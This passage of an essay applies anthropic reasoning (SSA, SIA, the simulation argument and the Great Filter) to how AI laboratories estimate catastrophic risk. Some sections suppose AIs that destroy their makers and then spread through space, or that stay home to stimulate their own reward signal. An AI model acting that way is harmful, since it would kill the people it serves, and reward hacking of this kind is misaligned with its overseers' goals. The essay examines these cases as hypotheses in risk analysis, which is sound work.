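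The post gives no figure for the second probability, although the argument depends on it because the first is easy to estimate. If half of all simulated people were involved in early AI, the likelihood ratio would be 50 million, and someone who began by putting the chance that they were in a simulation at 1 in a million would end up 98% confident of it. If one simulated person in a million were involved, the ratio would be 100, and the same person would end up at 1 in 10,000.

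That second probability has little support. The writer has an intuition that a superintelligence would have many reasons to simulate the people who created it, but calls this part of the argument "shaky". The post's more developed suggestion is that such an AI would want to know what other AIs exist in the universe. It couldn't visit them, so it would run many slightly different simulations of how they might have come about. To save effort, it would simulate the thoughts that most affect the outcome more often than others. On this account, people who shape an AI's goals would be more likely to be simulated than people who only make it more capable.

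*Our Reality* develops the same idea with a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that pursues a pointless goal at the expense of everything else. Its indifference is supposed to explain why the simulation contains so much suffering. But a commenter on *Our Reality* expected a simulation with a particular purpose to have physics much more tailored to that purpose than ours. Commenters on the earlier post also doubted that a superintelligence would spend effort simulating minds as inefficient as ours, when it could presumably study its rivals more directly.

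In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander apparently made a similar inference about himself. As his critics understood him, he thought that being much closer to the singularity than almost anyone in history was evidence that he lived in a simulation. (The singularity is the point at which AI begins to change the world faster than people can follow.)

One critic replied that a simulation needn't look like our world, which has a consistent past going back to the Big Bang. It could have a visible creator, or a history only a few days long. If only 1% of simulated people see a world like ours, seeing it favours an unsimulated world by 100 to 1. Simulation would still be more likely if simulated people outnumbered the others by 10,000 to 1. But simulators would have to be interested specifically in realistic histories, and the critic couldn't see why a superintelligence would prefer those to its other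 possible projects. One reply was that humans would love to simulate the origin of life, even though the first cells were far simpler than we are.

The critic also doubted that people near the singularity have much influence. An engineer who approves a small change to make a server slightly more reliable is working on AI but has little influence on history. Competition between companies may leave even senior staff with little choice. This matches MacAskill's conclusion and also undermines the simulation argument, because a simulator interested in decisive choices would have no reason to simulate that engineer.

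### Everyone is special in some respect

A commenter on the LessWrong post asked how likely it was that his name was Alex, given that his name was Alex. He meant that everybody is unusual in some way and can build a theory on it. Another commenter compared the argument to picking a random number from an enormous range, where each number is very improbable but one of them is certain to come up.

The post's author replied that someone observing the world from outside wouldn't single out a man for being named Alex, but would notice the people shaping its most consequential event. This is a fair but limited answer. Having a particular name is equally improbable in a simulation and outside one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Influence over AI would have a higher ratio if simulators cared about it.

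However, the theory about what simulators care about came from people who already knew they were involved in AI. A president might have supposed that simulators study politics, and an Olympic champion might have supposed that they enjoy sport. *Why I think we live in a “simulation”* lists entertaining public figures and a champion eater named Chestnut as signs that someone designed the world to be a good story. Suppose a simulator might have any of 1,000 such interests, all equally plausible in advance. The chance that a simulated person would be involved in AI then falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,000. The likelihood ratio drops from 50 million to 50,000, so a prior probability of one in a million for the simulation hypothesis rises to about 5% instead of 98%.

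Selection also affects who hears the argument. Alexander's critic pointed out that people who enjoy thought experiments about their own existence tend to be the people who start AI companies or study AI safety. If one in ten of the people who ever consider the argument are involved in AI, then the likelihood ratio among those who consider it can't exceed 10, even if every simulated person who considers it is involved in AI. A one in a million belief that one is simulated would rise to at most 1 in 100,000. A defender can ask why we should use this reference class rather than everyone who has ever lived, but they also have to justify the original argument's choice.

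### The founder and the cleaner

Even if simulators prefer to simulate important people, that preference may hardly affect what those people should believe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone runs both 1,000 simulations of the whole early AI era, each containing one copy of a laboratory's founder and one of the person who cleans its offices, and another million simulations of the founder alone.

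If these simulations exist, 1,000 out of 1,001 cleaners are in one, so the cleaner should put the chance of being simulated at 39.96%. The founder should put it at just under 40%. The extra million copies make a difference of only about 0.04 percentage points, because even the cleaner was nearly certain to be in a simulation if there were any. For both of them, the chance depends mostly on whether anyone runs such simulations, and the founder's importance is little evidence of that. SIA would raise the 40% figure for both of them.

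Their answers differ substantially only if simulators leave the cleaner out or include the cleaner without any experiences. A cleaner with experiences could then rule out being simulated, while the founder's probability of being simulated would still be 40%. To justify a higher probability, the founder needs SSA or a similar assumption, under which a world full of simulated founders makes being a founder less surprising.

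### One observation and three conclusions

The more probable one of these conclusions is, the less probability is left for the others. Suppose someone at a laboratory observes that they seem to be among the most influential people who will ever live. There are at least four explanations. Under SSA, the probability of the observation given each explanation is the share of people who would make that observation if the explanation were true. The table applies this to three people who start with different beliefs. The first two shares come from Mogensen's example, and the rest are invented.

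| Explanation | Share who would observe this | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short future, real influence | 10% | 4% → 14% | 10% → 86% | 1% → 2% |
| Long future, real influence | 0.01% | 75% → 0.3% | 88.9% → 0.8% | 88% → 0.2% |
| Long future, illusory influence | 10% | 20% → 69% | 1% → 9% | 1% → 2% |
| Simulation | 50% | 1% → 17% | 0.1% → 4% | 10% → 96% |

All three began by thinking that they probably had real influence over a long future, and all three abandoned that view. A now thinks the influence is an illusion, B expects extinction, and C believes the world is a simulation. They made the same observation and followed the same rule, but reached different conclusions because they started with different beliefs.

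Under SIA, the inference to doom disappears. There are 10 billion people with real influence whether the future is short or long, so the odds between those two explanations don't change. But SIA strengthens the other two explanations if they contain more people in the same position. If a tenth of a population of 100 trillion has illusory influence, that is 10 trillion people, or 1,000 times the number with real influence, so SIA multiplies the odds of illusory over real influence by 1,000.

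That factor shrinks once the person takes into account everything they know. A preacher who expected the end of the world in 1500 also thought his own time was decisive, but he had no laboratory test results. The person's inference depends on how probable those particular results would be if AI were to turn out to be an ordinary technology. They can use such evidence to determine whether their influence is real, but not whether they are in a simulation, since a faithful simulation would contain the same test results. The evidence also has no bearing on the choice between SSA and SIA.

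### What each conclusion does to a risk estimate

Suppose a laboratory puts the risk of human extinction this century at 5%, including one percentage point from its own models. If it accepts Mogensen's argument, its total estimate rises to about 98%, and its estimate for its own models rises to nearly 20%. But its estimates for engineered diseases and other developers' models rise by the same factor. The argument therefore gives the laboratory no reason to think its models are more dangerous relative to other threats, and no way to tell which model to hold back.

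If the laboratory decides instead that it is less important than it seemed, its estimate may or may not change, depending on the reason:

- If AI is less powerful than it looks, a catastrophe is less likely and the estimate should fall.
- If a rival would soon build the same system, the laboratory's next model is as dangerous as before, but cancelling it would do less to protect anyone.
- If nobody can steer the outcome, the estimate stays the same and only the hope of lowering it fades.

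Importance in Mogensen's sense covers harm as well as good. A laboratory that doubts it is one of the few actors able to save the world should, for the same reason, doubt that it is one of the few able to end it. Applying the low prior only to the benefits of caution would be inconsistent.

The simulation argument could raise the estimate of catastrophic risk. According to *Our Reality*, a paperclip maximizer would simulate sane species less often, because AIs that share their creators' values are fewer and less varied, so it needs fewer simulations to sample them. Suppose half of all civilisations are careful and half are reckless, and simulators run the reckless ones nine times as often. Someone certain of being in a simulation should then be 90% confident that their civilisation is reckless. If they put the chance of being in a simulation at 50%, their confidence should be 70%. If they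 put it at 1%, their confidence should be 50.4%, barely above the original 50%.

If developers are in a simulation, they also face the risk that its owner will switch it off after collecting enough data. No safety test could detect that risk, and a laboratory has no obvious way to reduce it. The risk from the model itself stays the same, so a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the original world would have the same chance in a faithful copy.

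## The Great Filter and humanity as an early actor

Humanity as a whole is also an early actor. It has not yet built the technologies that may decide its future, and it knows of no other civilisation that has. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so other civilisations could have built such technologies before us, but astronomers have found no sign that any did. Some people treat this lack of signs as evidence about humanity's future.

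The best-known version of the idea comes from Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998). Humanity seems to have some chance of spreading through space and lasting. But the space near us looks dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to a lasting civilisation that spreads through space. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so low. It might be one nearly impossible step, such as the origin of life, or several hard ones. If the hard steps are behind us, we have already been lucky, but if they are ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to spread, whether it dies out or stays at home.

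Even a small remaining part of the filter would be bad news. Astronomers can see more than 10²⁰ stars, and no visible civilisation has spread from any of them. Suppose the filter is a factor of 10²⁰ and 18 of those 20 powers of ten are behind us. The remaining factor is 10², so our chance of spreading would be 1 in 100.

### Two worlds of a million planets

Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA puts much of the filter ahead of us. Her diagram shows three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first, before intelligence in the second and before the settlement of space in the last. According to Hanson's blog post *Very Bad News*, the last world contains three-fifths of the civilisations at our stage, so SIA gives it a probability of 3/5.

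The effect is much stronger with larger numbers. Suppose there are two possible worlds, equally likely at first, with a million planets each:

- In the early-filter world, 10 civilisations reach our stage and all 10 go on to spread.
- In the late-filter world, 10,000 civilisations reach our stage and 10 go on to spread.

Suppose also that ten spreading civilisations are too few for us to expect to see one. An empty sky is then equally likely in both worlds. But the late-filter world has 1,000 times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1. This lowers our chance of spreading from about 50%, the average of 100% and 0.1%, to about 0.2%. Counting gives the same answer, since the two worlds together contain 10,010 civilisations at our stage, of which 20 spread.

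The empty sky matters because it rules out a third world, in which 10,000 civilisations reach our stage and all of them spread. If all three worlds were equally likely at first, our chance of getting through would be:

| | Before looking at the sky | After finding it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Without SIA | 67% | 50% |
| With SIA | 50% | 0.2% |

SIA and the empty sky each lower estimates of humanity's long-term prospects only modestly. Together they lower them drastically, because SIA makes it very unlikely that civilisations are rare, and the empty sky rules out civilisations being both common and successful.

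The fact that we see no other civilisations rules out the third scenario only if earlier civilisations had time to spread. If civilisations everywhere began to reach our stage at about the same time, thousands of them could be about to succeed without having seen one another.

### Why SIA does not cancel the bad news

Hanson had rejected the doomsday argument from birth order because SIA cancels it. After seeing Grace's argument, he wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity and had become much keener on building refuges.

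A short and a long series of AI developers each contain exactly one fifth laboratory, but the possible worlds in Grace's argument differ in how many civilisations reach our stage. SIA therefore still favours the late-filter world after we learn that we are at this stage.

Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a civilisation that fails has 100 billion people in total, and one that spreads has 100 trillion. The first 100 billion people of each civilisation make up 0.1% of everyone in the early-filter world and 50% of everyone in the late-filter world. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, finding yourself among those early people favours the late filter by about 500 to 1. If the class includes only people at our stage, the ratio is 1 to 1. The abstract of Grace's thesis, reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), reports a similar pattern. Of the three anthropic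 principles she examined, two reliably implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction, while SSA gave different results with some parameters.

Brian Tomasik raised an objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* and then withdrew it. He argued that we know so much about our planet, including its history and its distance from the Sun, that probably no other planet within reach of our telescopes matches the description. Either world would then contain only one civilisation with exactly our evidence, so SIA would not favour the late filter.

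He realised that this compares only cases in which we already exist on Earth. Suppose an early filter leaves life on one planet in four, and a late filter allows it on all four. The chance that the Earth is inhabited is 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late filter, so finding ourselves here favours the late filter by 4 to 1. In the larger example, the Earth's chance of producing a civilisation like ours is 10 in a million with the early filter and 10,000 in a million with the late filter, so the ratio is again 1,000.

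### From two worlds to a range

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a more realistic model. Civilisations at our stage appear at random places in the universe, at an unknown rate. A fraction *q* of them go on to spread between galaxies. Each of these fills a growing sphere whose edge moves at speed *v*, and no new civilisation can arise inside it. The rate at which civilisations appear is so uncertain that Olson and Ord give equal prior probability to each order of magnitude over a very wide range.

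SIA favours a high rate, since that means more civilisations like ours. But if many of them spread quickly, they fill the universe and leave little room for newcomers. A world can hold many young civilisations only if few of them spread or if they spread slowly. The number it can hold is proportional to 1/*q* and, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, to 1/*v*³. SIA therefore changes the prior probabilities as follows, after rescaling so that each set adds up to 1:

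P(*q*) → P(*q*)/*q*

P(*v*) → P(*v*)/*v*³

For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 50% or 1% of civilisations like ours spread. Under SIA, the lower figure becomes 50 times as likely as the higher one, and their estimate of our own chance of spreading falls from about 25% to 2%.

A low *q* could have harmless causes, such as a preference for staying at home. But if civilisations have to pass several independent challenges, *q* is the product of the chances of passing each one. SIA then divides the prior for each chance in the same way, which makes us more pessimistic about surviving as well as about wanting to leave.

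In this model, searching distant galaxies and finding nobody does not change the estimate of *q*. The number of visible civilisations depends on the rate at which young civilisations appear multiplied by the fraction that spread, so finding none could result from a low value of either. The model already takes into account that nobody has occupied our own region. If humanity began to spread between galaxies, the estimate would return to its original value, but by then it would be informative only about other civilisations.

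Olson and Ord suggest testing the reasoning by its prediction about the top speed of space travel. It implies that someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% confident in the lower one. Olson and Ord therefore expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft at 20% of the speed of light, to meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, that would also discredit the reasoning's pessimism about human survival.

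The test is weaker than it sounds. The prediction of low speeds would disappear completely if a search able to detect every spreading civilisation within view had found none. Olson and Ord leave open how close existing astronomy comes to such a search. Starshot could also fail for reasons unrelated to any universal speed limit, such as a lack of money.

### Would a destructive AI be visible?

Gregory Lewis argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) that even if most civilisations fail soon after reaching our stage, AI is not the cause, though it is an obvious candidate. An AI that destroyed its makers might go on to use the resources of other stars. If so, we should see such AIs spreading across the sky, or they should already have destroyed us. In the LessWrong version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, he credits a remark of Hanson's for the idea and Grace for a fuller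 treatment. He adds that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect AI to be the main danger.

The two-world example shows how strong this effect can be. The late-filter world contains only ten spreading civilisations. If AIs had caused even half of the 9,990 failures and then spread, there would also be about 5,000 spreading AIs, and someone would probably have seen them. Suppose instead that in each world, two of the ten things that spread are AIs that destroyed their makers. Before applying SIA, a civilisation at our stage has about a 10% chance of being destroyed by such an AI, the average of 2 in 10 and 2 in 10,000. After applying SIA, the chance is 4 in 10,010, or 0.04%. Someone who accepts Grace's whole argument should therefore become much less worried about AIs that destroy their makers and spread, despite becoming much more worried about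 humanity's prospects overall.

Commenters on Lewis's post suggested two ways around the objection. The first is that AIs might spread at nearly the speed of light. An AI moving at 99.9% of that speed would cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years and arrive only 100 years after the first light from its home, so an empty sky would be poor evidence that none was coming. But another commenter replied that if such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, so nearly all civilisations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. Olson and Ord's model penalises fast expansion for the same reason.

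The second is that an AI might kill its makers and stay at home, perhaps because its only goal was to stimulate its own reward signal. Any particular AI might do this, but it could explain a late filter only if nearly all the AIs built by thousands of unrelated civilisations stayed at home. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes a similar point about self-destruction in general, which would do little to explain the silence if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves.

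Lewis's objection doesn't apply to every catastrophe that involves AI. A war that AI made worse, or a pandemic designed with a model's help, could end a civilisation without leaving an AI able to spread. So could an AI that killed its makers before it could run power stations and factories without them.

His objection also doesn't show that AI is safe. As Lewis points out, a planet might have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and that life might then have only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. The sky would be silent because intelligent life was rare, but AI would still be the greatest danger to any that existed. A commenter who described himself as a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI risk, said that none of the researchers there had ever used destructive AI to explain the silence, and that they thought it made the silence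 harder to explain.

### Is an empty sky surprising?

The filter may seem to need a special explanation only because people are too confident about how common life is. They usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. They typically use a single best guess for each factor.

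Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how misleading point estimates can be. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes very low at once.

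Real uncertainty is much greater. Nobody knows how life began, and Sandberg and colleagues think that reasonable estimates of how often it begins span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Before accounting for our failure to detect other civilizations, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on which evidence they use.

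The silence is therefore mostly evidence that life is rare. It lowers their median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but their median estimate of how long detectable civilisations last by a factor of at most about two. They conclude that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival. That conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

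This is a good answer to anyone who reasons only from the fact that we see no aliens, but it doesn't answer Grace's argument. SIA penalises worlds more heavily the rarer life is in them. Suppose someone thinks a late filter is a million times less likely than an early one, but would allow a trillion times as many civilisations at our stage. SIA would still favour the late filter by a million to one. Toby Ord co-wrote both this paper and the more pessimistic one with Olson, which differs mainly in using SIA.

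### Simulated civilisations

SIA counts everyone whose situation looks like ours, which could include people in computer simulations. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that counting simulated people removes the reason to expect a late filter.

If each of the ten civilisations that spread runs a trillion simulations of civilisations at our stage, the early-filter and late-filter worlds each contain ten trillion simulated civilisations. The early-filter world also contains 10 unsimulated ones, and the late-filter world contains 10,000. These totals are almost equal, so SIA barely shifts the odds, which stay about even.

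Doubting that anyone will run such simulations makes little difference. A world with ten trillion simulated civilisations has a billion times as many in our apparent position as a late-filter world with no simulations. Even if the simulations seemed a million times less likely at first, SIA would favour them by 1,000 to 1. It would also favour worlds where successful civilisations use nearly all the available resources for simulations, whereas a strong late filter would leave many of those resources unused.

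Some reasons for pessimism remain. If we assume we are not simulated, only the 10 or 10,000 unsimulated civilisations matter, and SIA again favours the late filter by 1,000 to 1. If we are simulated, our prospects may be no better. Simulating an early civilisation takes far less computation than simulating one that has settled many galaxies, so most simulations would probably end before their inhabitants spread.

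Xu and Shulman work out what someone who uses SIA should believe, but they do not endorse SIA. Anyone who accepts SIA's conclusion about the filter but dismisses its conclusion about simulations needs a reason for treating the two differently, since both come from counting observers in our situation.

### What a laboratory could take from this

Suppose a laboratory accepts SIA and assumes that it is not in a simulation. It worries that somebody will use an AI model to help design a pandemic that would end a civilisation without leaving anything visible from space. It thinks civilisations like ours have either a 90% or a 50% chance of avoiding this and considers the two equally likely. Under Olson and Ord's rule, its estimate of the risk rises from 30% to about 36%.

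This figure is very sensitive to extreme possibilities. If the laboratory thought there was just a 1% chance that only one civilisation in a million avoids such a catastrophe, the same rule would put the risk at 99.99%. The laboratory could not find out whether that 1% was reasonable by testing its own models.

The increase, whatever its size, applies to humanity as a whole. Developers that start with the same beliefs should all make the same adjustment, whether they were the first to build very capable AI or the fiftieth, because the order in which they build it doesn't affect how many civilisations reach our stage. The adjustment also gives no reason to think that one developer's model is more dangerous than another's.

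The rule applies only to dangers that every civilisation at our stage must face, which may include the general difficulty of keeping dangerous biological knowledge from people who would misuse it. It doesn't apply to a badly protected server at one company, so the laboratory should estimate that risk from its own security records.

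## How far this reasoning can be trusted and whether it should change decisions

A laboratory that knows its own servers well can estimate the risk of a break-in without cosmological arguments. The same may be true of most other risks. Once a developer knows its systems, tests and incidents in detail, the fact that it is early, or that it has survived, may add nothing to its risk estimates.

### When detailed evidence makes position irrelevant

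A commenter on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* imagines waking up in a room with a message on the wall. According to the message, you had either a 1% or a 99% chance of being killed in your sleep, and the outside of the door is green in the first case and red in the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand, waking up favours green by 99 to 1. But if you open the door and see that it is red, you should expect another night there to be extremely dangerous even though you survived the last one, because your survival is no longer evidence about the risk once you know the colour.

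Statisticians call this screening off. A developer's other evidence E screens off its position if position and risk are independent given E:

P(high risk | E, position) = P(high risk | E)

Equivalently, among developers with evidence E, the position is equally probable whether the risk is high or low, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Here is a case where the condition holds. Suppose 60% of first developers skip a certain containment check, compared with 20% of later ones, because nobody has yet shown them why it matters. The risk is 10% without the check and 1% with it, whoever builds the system. An outsider who knows only whether a developer was first or later should put the risk at 6.4% for the first and 2.8% for a later one. Someone who knows from the logs that the developer ran the check should put it at 1% in both cases.

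A developer's position still matters if it affects how good the evidence is. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and two developers each report that their model passed a safety evaluation that all safe models pass. The first developer wrote its evaluation before anybody knew how such models fail, so half of dangerous models would pass it. The later developer learned from other people's incidents, so only a tenth of dangerous models would pass its evaluation. The risk after a pass is 5.3% for the first developer and 1.1% for the later one. Position would stop mattering if both could measure how good their evaluations were, but the first developer has the fewest known failures to check its evaluation against. The correction for overconfident first movers can also still be needed when the evidence is detailed, because it accounts for mistakes people make in interpreting that evidence.

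Under SSA, rank is harder to screen off. In the example of ten or a thousand developers, being fifth favoured a short series by 100 to 1. Tests of the fifth developer's model can't change that factor; they can only lower the probability it multiplies. If tests cut the chance that a catastrophe ends the series early to 1%, and there is a 40% chance that something else ends it early and a 59% chance that the series is long, taking the developer's rank into account raises the 1% to about 2.4%.

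Thomas points out that if some future event determines whether doom comes early or late, people alive now have already ruled out every rank that could occur only in a long history, so learning their exact rank should change little. Similarly, a laboratory that knows it is among the first ten had a one in ten chance of being fifth whether the series is short or long. A supporter of SSA can reply that the shift came earlier, when the laboratory learned that it was among the first ten. But this reply again requires the laboratory to imagine forgetting when it was founded.

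*The Meta-Anthropic Argument* objects to this step. The more known facts you leave out of your reasoning, the less you can trust the result, and if one of those facts is unusual, you will probably reach a strange conclusion. This is good advice, but it doesn't refute SSA, because SSA's supporters also take every fact into account in the end. The dispute is about what to believe before doing so.

### Three rules and three arguments

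Where detailed evidence does not settle the matter, the answer depends on which rule you use. SSA and SIA are two options. Another is to set your confidence equal to the known chances, which Thomas extends to people who are unsure who they are or what time it is. Under his extended rule, your confidence that you have some feature should equal the expected number of observers in your situation who have it, divided by the expected number of all observers in your situation.

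His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it lands. If it landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Before the toss, the expected number of wakings with the coin on heads is 1/2, and the expected total number of wakings is 3/2. Thomas divides the first by the second to get 1/3. SIA also gives 1/3, while SSA gives 1/2.

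The table applies the rules to three arguments from earlier sections. Each starts with even odds, and the last column assumes those odds are known chances.

| Argument | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only those at the same stage | SIA | Known chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank: probability that the fifth developer is in a short series | 99% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival: odds that eruptions are rare, after one in eleven periods | 7.8 to 1 | 1 to 3.9 | 72 to 1 | 72 to 1 |
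| Silent sky: chance that our civilisation spreads | 0.3% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Someone who finds all three arguments frightening must be changing rules between them, because no column of the table is alarming in every row. When the reference class includes everyone, SSA makes a short series and a late filter likely, but survival is reassuring. With the narrow class, only the record of survival is alarming. Under SIA with known chances, only the silent sky is alarming.

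The first two columns also show that all three arguments do badly on Bostrom's standard of robustness to the choice of reference class. The survival argument even changes direction when the class changes. The prisoner's 90% confidence that his cell is blue easily meets the standard. Adding everyone outside the dungeon to the class doesn't change it, because he knows he is inside.

Nobody knows the chance that a series of AI developers will be short, or that the filter lies ahead, so the last column may not let us avoid choosing between SSA and SIA. Thomas himself thinks SIA is weakly motivated. If you can be certain that you exist before looking at any evidence, your existence can't be evidence for a large population. But when the chances are known, his rule gives the same answers as SIA.

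In cosmology, too, predictions based on selection effects can depend heavily on how observers are counted. The cosmological constant measures the energy of empty space, and it is far smaller than simple theory suggests. Some cosmologists explain this by supposing that there are many universes and that we should expect to see a value typical of those with observers. They assume that the number of observers is proportional to the number of galaxies. In 2006 Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, instead weighted universes by how many observations their inhabitants could ever make. The probability of seeing a value at least as large as ours then fell to about 1 in 100,000. Assuming that intelligent life typically arose ten times sooner raised the probability only to about 1 in 2,000.

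Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than the usual one, and they conclude that this kind of reasoning is ill-defined. Their exact figure depends on a smallest possible value for the constant, which they had to assume because the weight they give a universe grows without limit as the constant shrinks. But that sensitivity supports their conclusion, since a modest change in what they counted moved the answer by several orders of magnitude. A laboratory faces the same difficulty, because it could count developers, employees or customers and has no better reason for its choice.

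### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the philosopher who tells physicists to skip their experiment. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares a universe with a trillion observers to one with a trillion trillion trillion. The "presumptuous philosopher" will bet on the larger one at odds of a trillion trillion to one. If the experiment then favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the larger by a million trillion to one.

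Armstrong adds that the effect cancels out, as it did for the fifth developer, if each universe contains only one such philosopher.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, agrees that the presumptuous philosopher's confidence is a bad result, but doubts that it should decide the matter. If Beauty should favour tails by 2 to 1 when tails means two wakings, it is hard to see why she shouldn't favour it by a trillion to one when tails means a trillion wakings. The philosopher just applies the same reasoning to physics. Carlsmith compares the case to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because every way of avoiding it seems worse. He suspects that the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion is similar, but doesn't say that we should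 accept it.

SSA can produce equally extreme confidence in the other direction. Suppose each of the two universes contains exactly one planet matching everything we know about ours, and that planet has the same population in both. If the reference class includes all observers, finding ourselves on that planet favours the smaller universe by a trillion trillion to one. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument.

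Carlsmith lists many problems with SIA. It makes him certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like him, but gives him little guidance about which infinite universe he is in. If a god creates one infinite set of copies of you after heads and two after tails, it isn't clear whether there are more of you after tails. Carlsmith also tries to make SIA more intuitive by describing it as indifference between all the people you might be, weighted by how likely each is to exist. Beauty would then give heads 1/3. But she could reason that because tails is now twice as likely as heads, each person in the tails world is twice as likely to exist, which lowers heads to 1/5. Repeating the reasoning lowers it to 1/9, and eventually she is certain of tails.

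*Better and worse ways of stating SIA*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that the different ways of stating SIA all lead to the same calculations. If rewording a rule makes it seem more plausible, that is a reason to be wary of both SIA and SSA. Carlsmith prefers SIA but is unsure what it implies about the real world. He thinks a better theory may exist, but he is pessimistic about finding one that keeps the answers people like and avoids the ones they don't.

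### Should an unreliable argument count for something?

Suppose ordinary evidence puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at 10%, and you have 10% credence in a rule that would multiply the odds by 100. That rule would turn odds of 1:9 into 100:9, or a risk of about 92%. Weighting the two estimates by your credence gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 92%, or about 18%, so the rule nearly doubles your estimate even though you think it is probably wrong.

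This approach has some merit. An engineer who thinks a calculation has a 10% chance of containing an error should allow for that error, and the same might apply to an error in the rules of reasoning. Averaging also limits how much a strange rule can change the estimate. If the rule multiplied the odds by a trillion instead of 100, the average would still be only 19%.

But it isn't clear what to average. The next table compares three methods, first with only the alarming rule and then with another 10% credence in an opposite rule that divides the odds by 100.

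| Method | Alarming rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 18% | 17% |
| Average the logarithms of the odds | 15% | 10% |
| Average the multipliers, then apply the result to the odds | 55% | 55% |

When you average probabilities, the reassuring rule hardly offsets the alarming one, because an estimate of 10% has much more room to rise than to fall. The effect is greater for smaller risks. Together, the two rules would raise an estimate of 0.1% based on ordinary evidence to about 1%, but would lower one of 90% to about 83%. So part of the change comes from the method and would appear for any hazard, even one that nobody had linked to anthropic reasoning.

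Some of these calculations lower the estimated risk. In one version of the developer series, SSA lowered the risk of catastrophe from 42% to 20%. The chance that an AI destroys its makers and then spreads fell from about 10% to 0.04% when SIA and the silent sky were both taken into account. Including only the alarming results in an average would mean selecting evidence by its conclusion.

Treating a rule of reasoning like a hypothesis about the world creates a deeper problem. Suppose the model passes a test that all safe models pass and one in ten dangerous models pass. The ordinary estimate falls from 10% to 1.1%, and the estimate under the alarming rule falls from 92% to 53%. Averaging these with the original weights gives about 6%, but updating the earlier 18% as an ordinary probability gives 2.2%. The second figure is lower because ordinary updating also cuts the credence in the alarming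 rule from 10% to about 2%, since a pass was much less likely under that rule.

A developer who keeps the credence at 10% will have inconsistent estimates before and after the test, which someone could exploit with a series of bets. A developer who lowers it is treating a safety test as evidence about how observers should reason about their own existence, which is hard to believe. So the average is better as a rough check on how much the rules matter than as the developer's estimate. It would be more informative to report the 10% from ordinary evidence and, separately, how far each rule would move it.

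Leaving position out of an estimate amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which is itself an assumption. SIA supports that ratio for the fifth developer's rank, but not for the silent sky. Carlsmith thinks people should avoid extreme updates from these arguments at this stage, but he also warns against ignoring them, because people who never examine them are more likely to make simple mistakes, such as being misled by the doomsday argument.

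### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong proposes to stop looking for the right probability and ask directly what to do. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, before the toss, she plans how much to pay. If she pays £*x*, she will lose *x* after heads, and after tails she will buy two coupons and gain 2(1 − *x*). Her expected profit is

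½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

This is positive if the price is below about 67p. She needs only the coin's ordinary chance of one half and the fact that she will make the same decision at both wakings. Armstrong assumes she can commit on Sunday to following the plan.

The calculation above assumes that she wants to make as much money in total as possible. If she cares about the average profit per waking instead, a coupon is worth buying only below 50p. So she acts as if she used SIA if she cares about totals and SSA if she cares about averages, though in neither case has she calculated a probability for heads on waking.

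For the same reason, her behaviour doesn't reveal which rule she uses. The highest price she will pay depends both on the rule and on whether she counts the profit from both wakings:

| | Counts only this coupon | Counts both coupons after tails |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | 50p | 67p |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | 67p | 80p |

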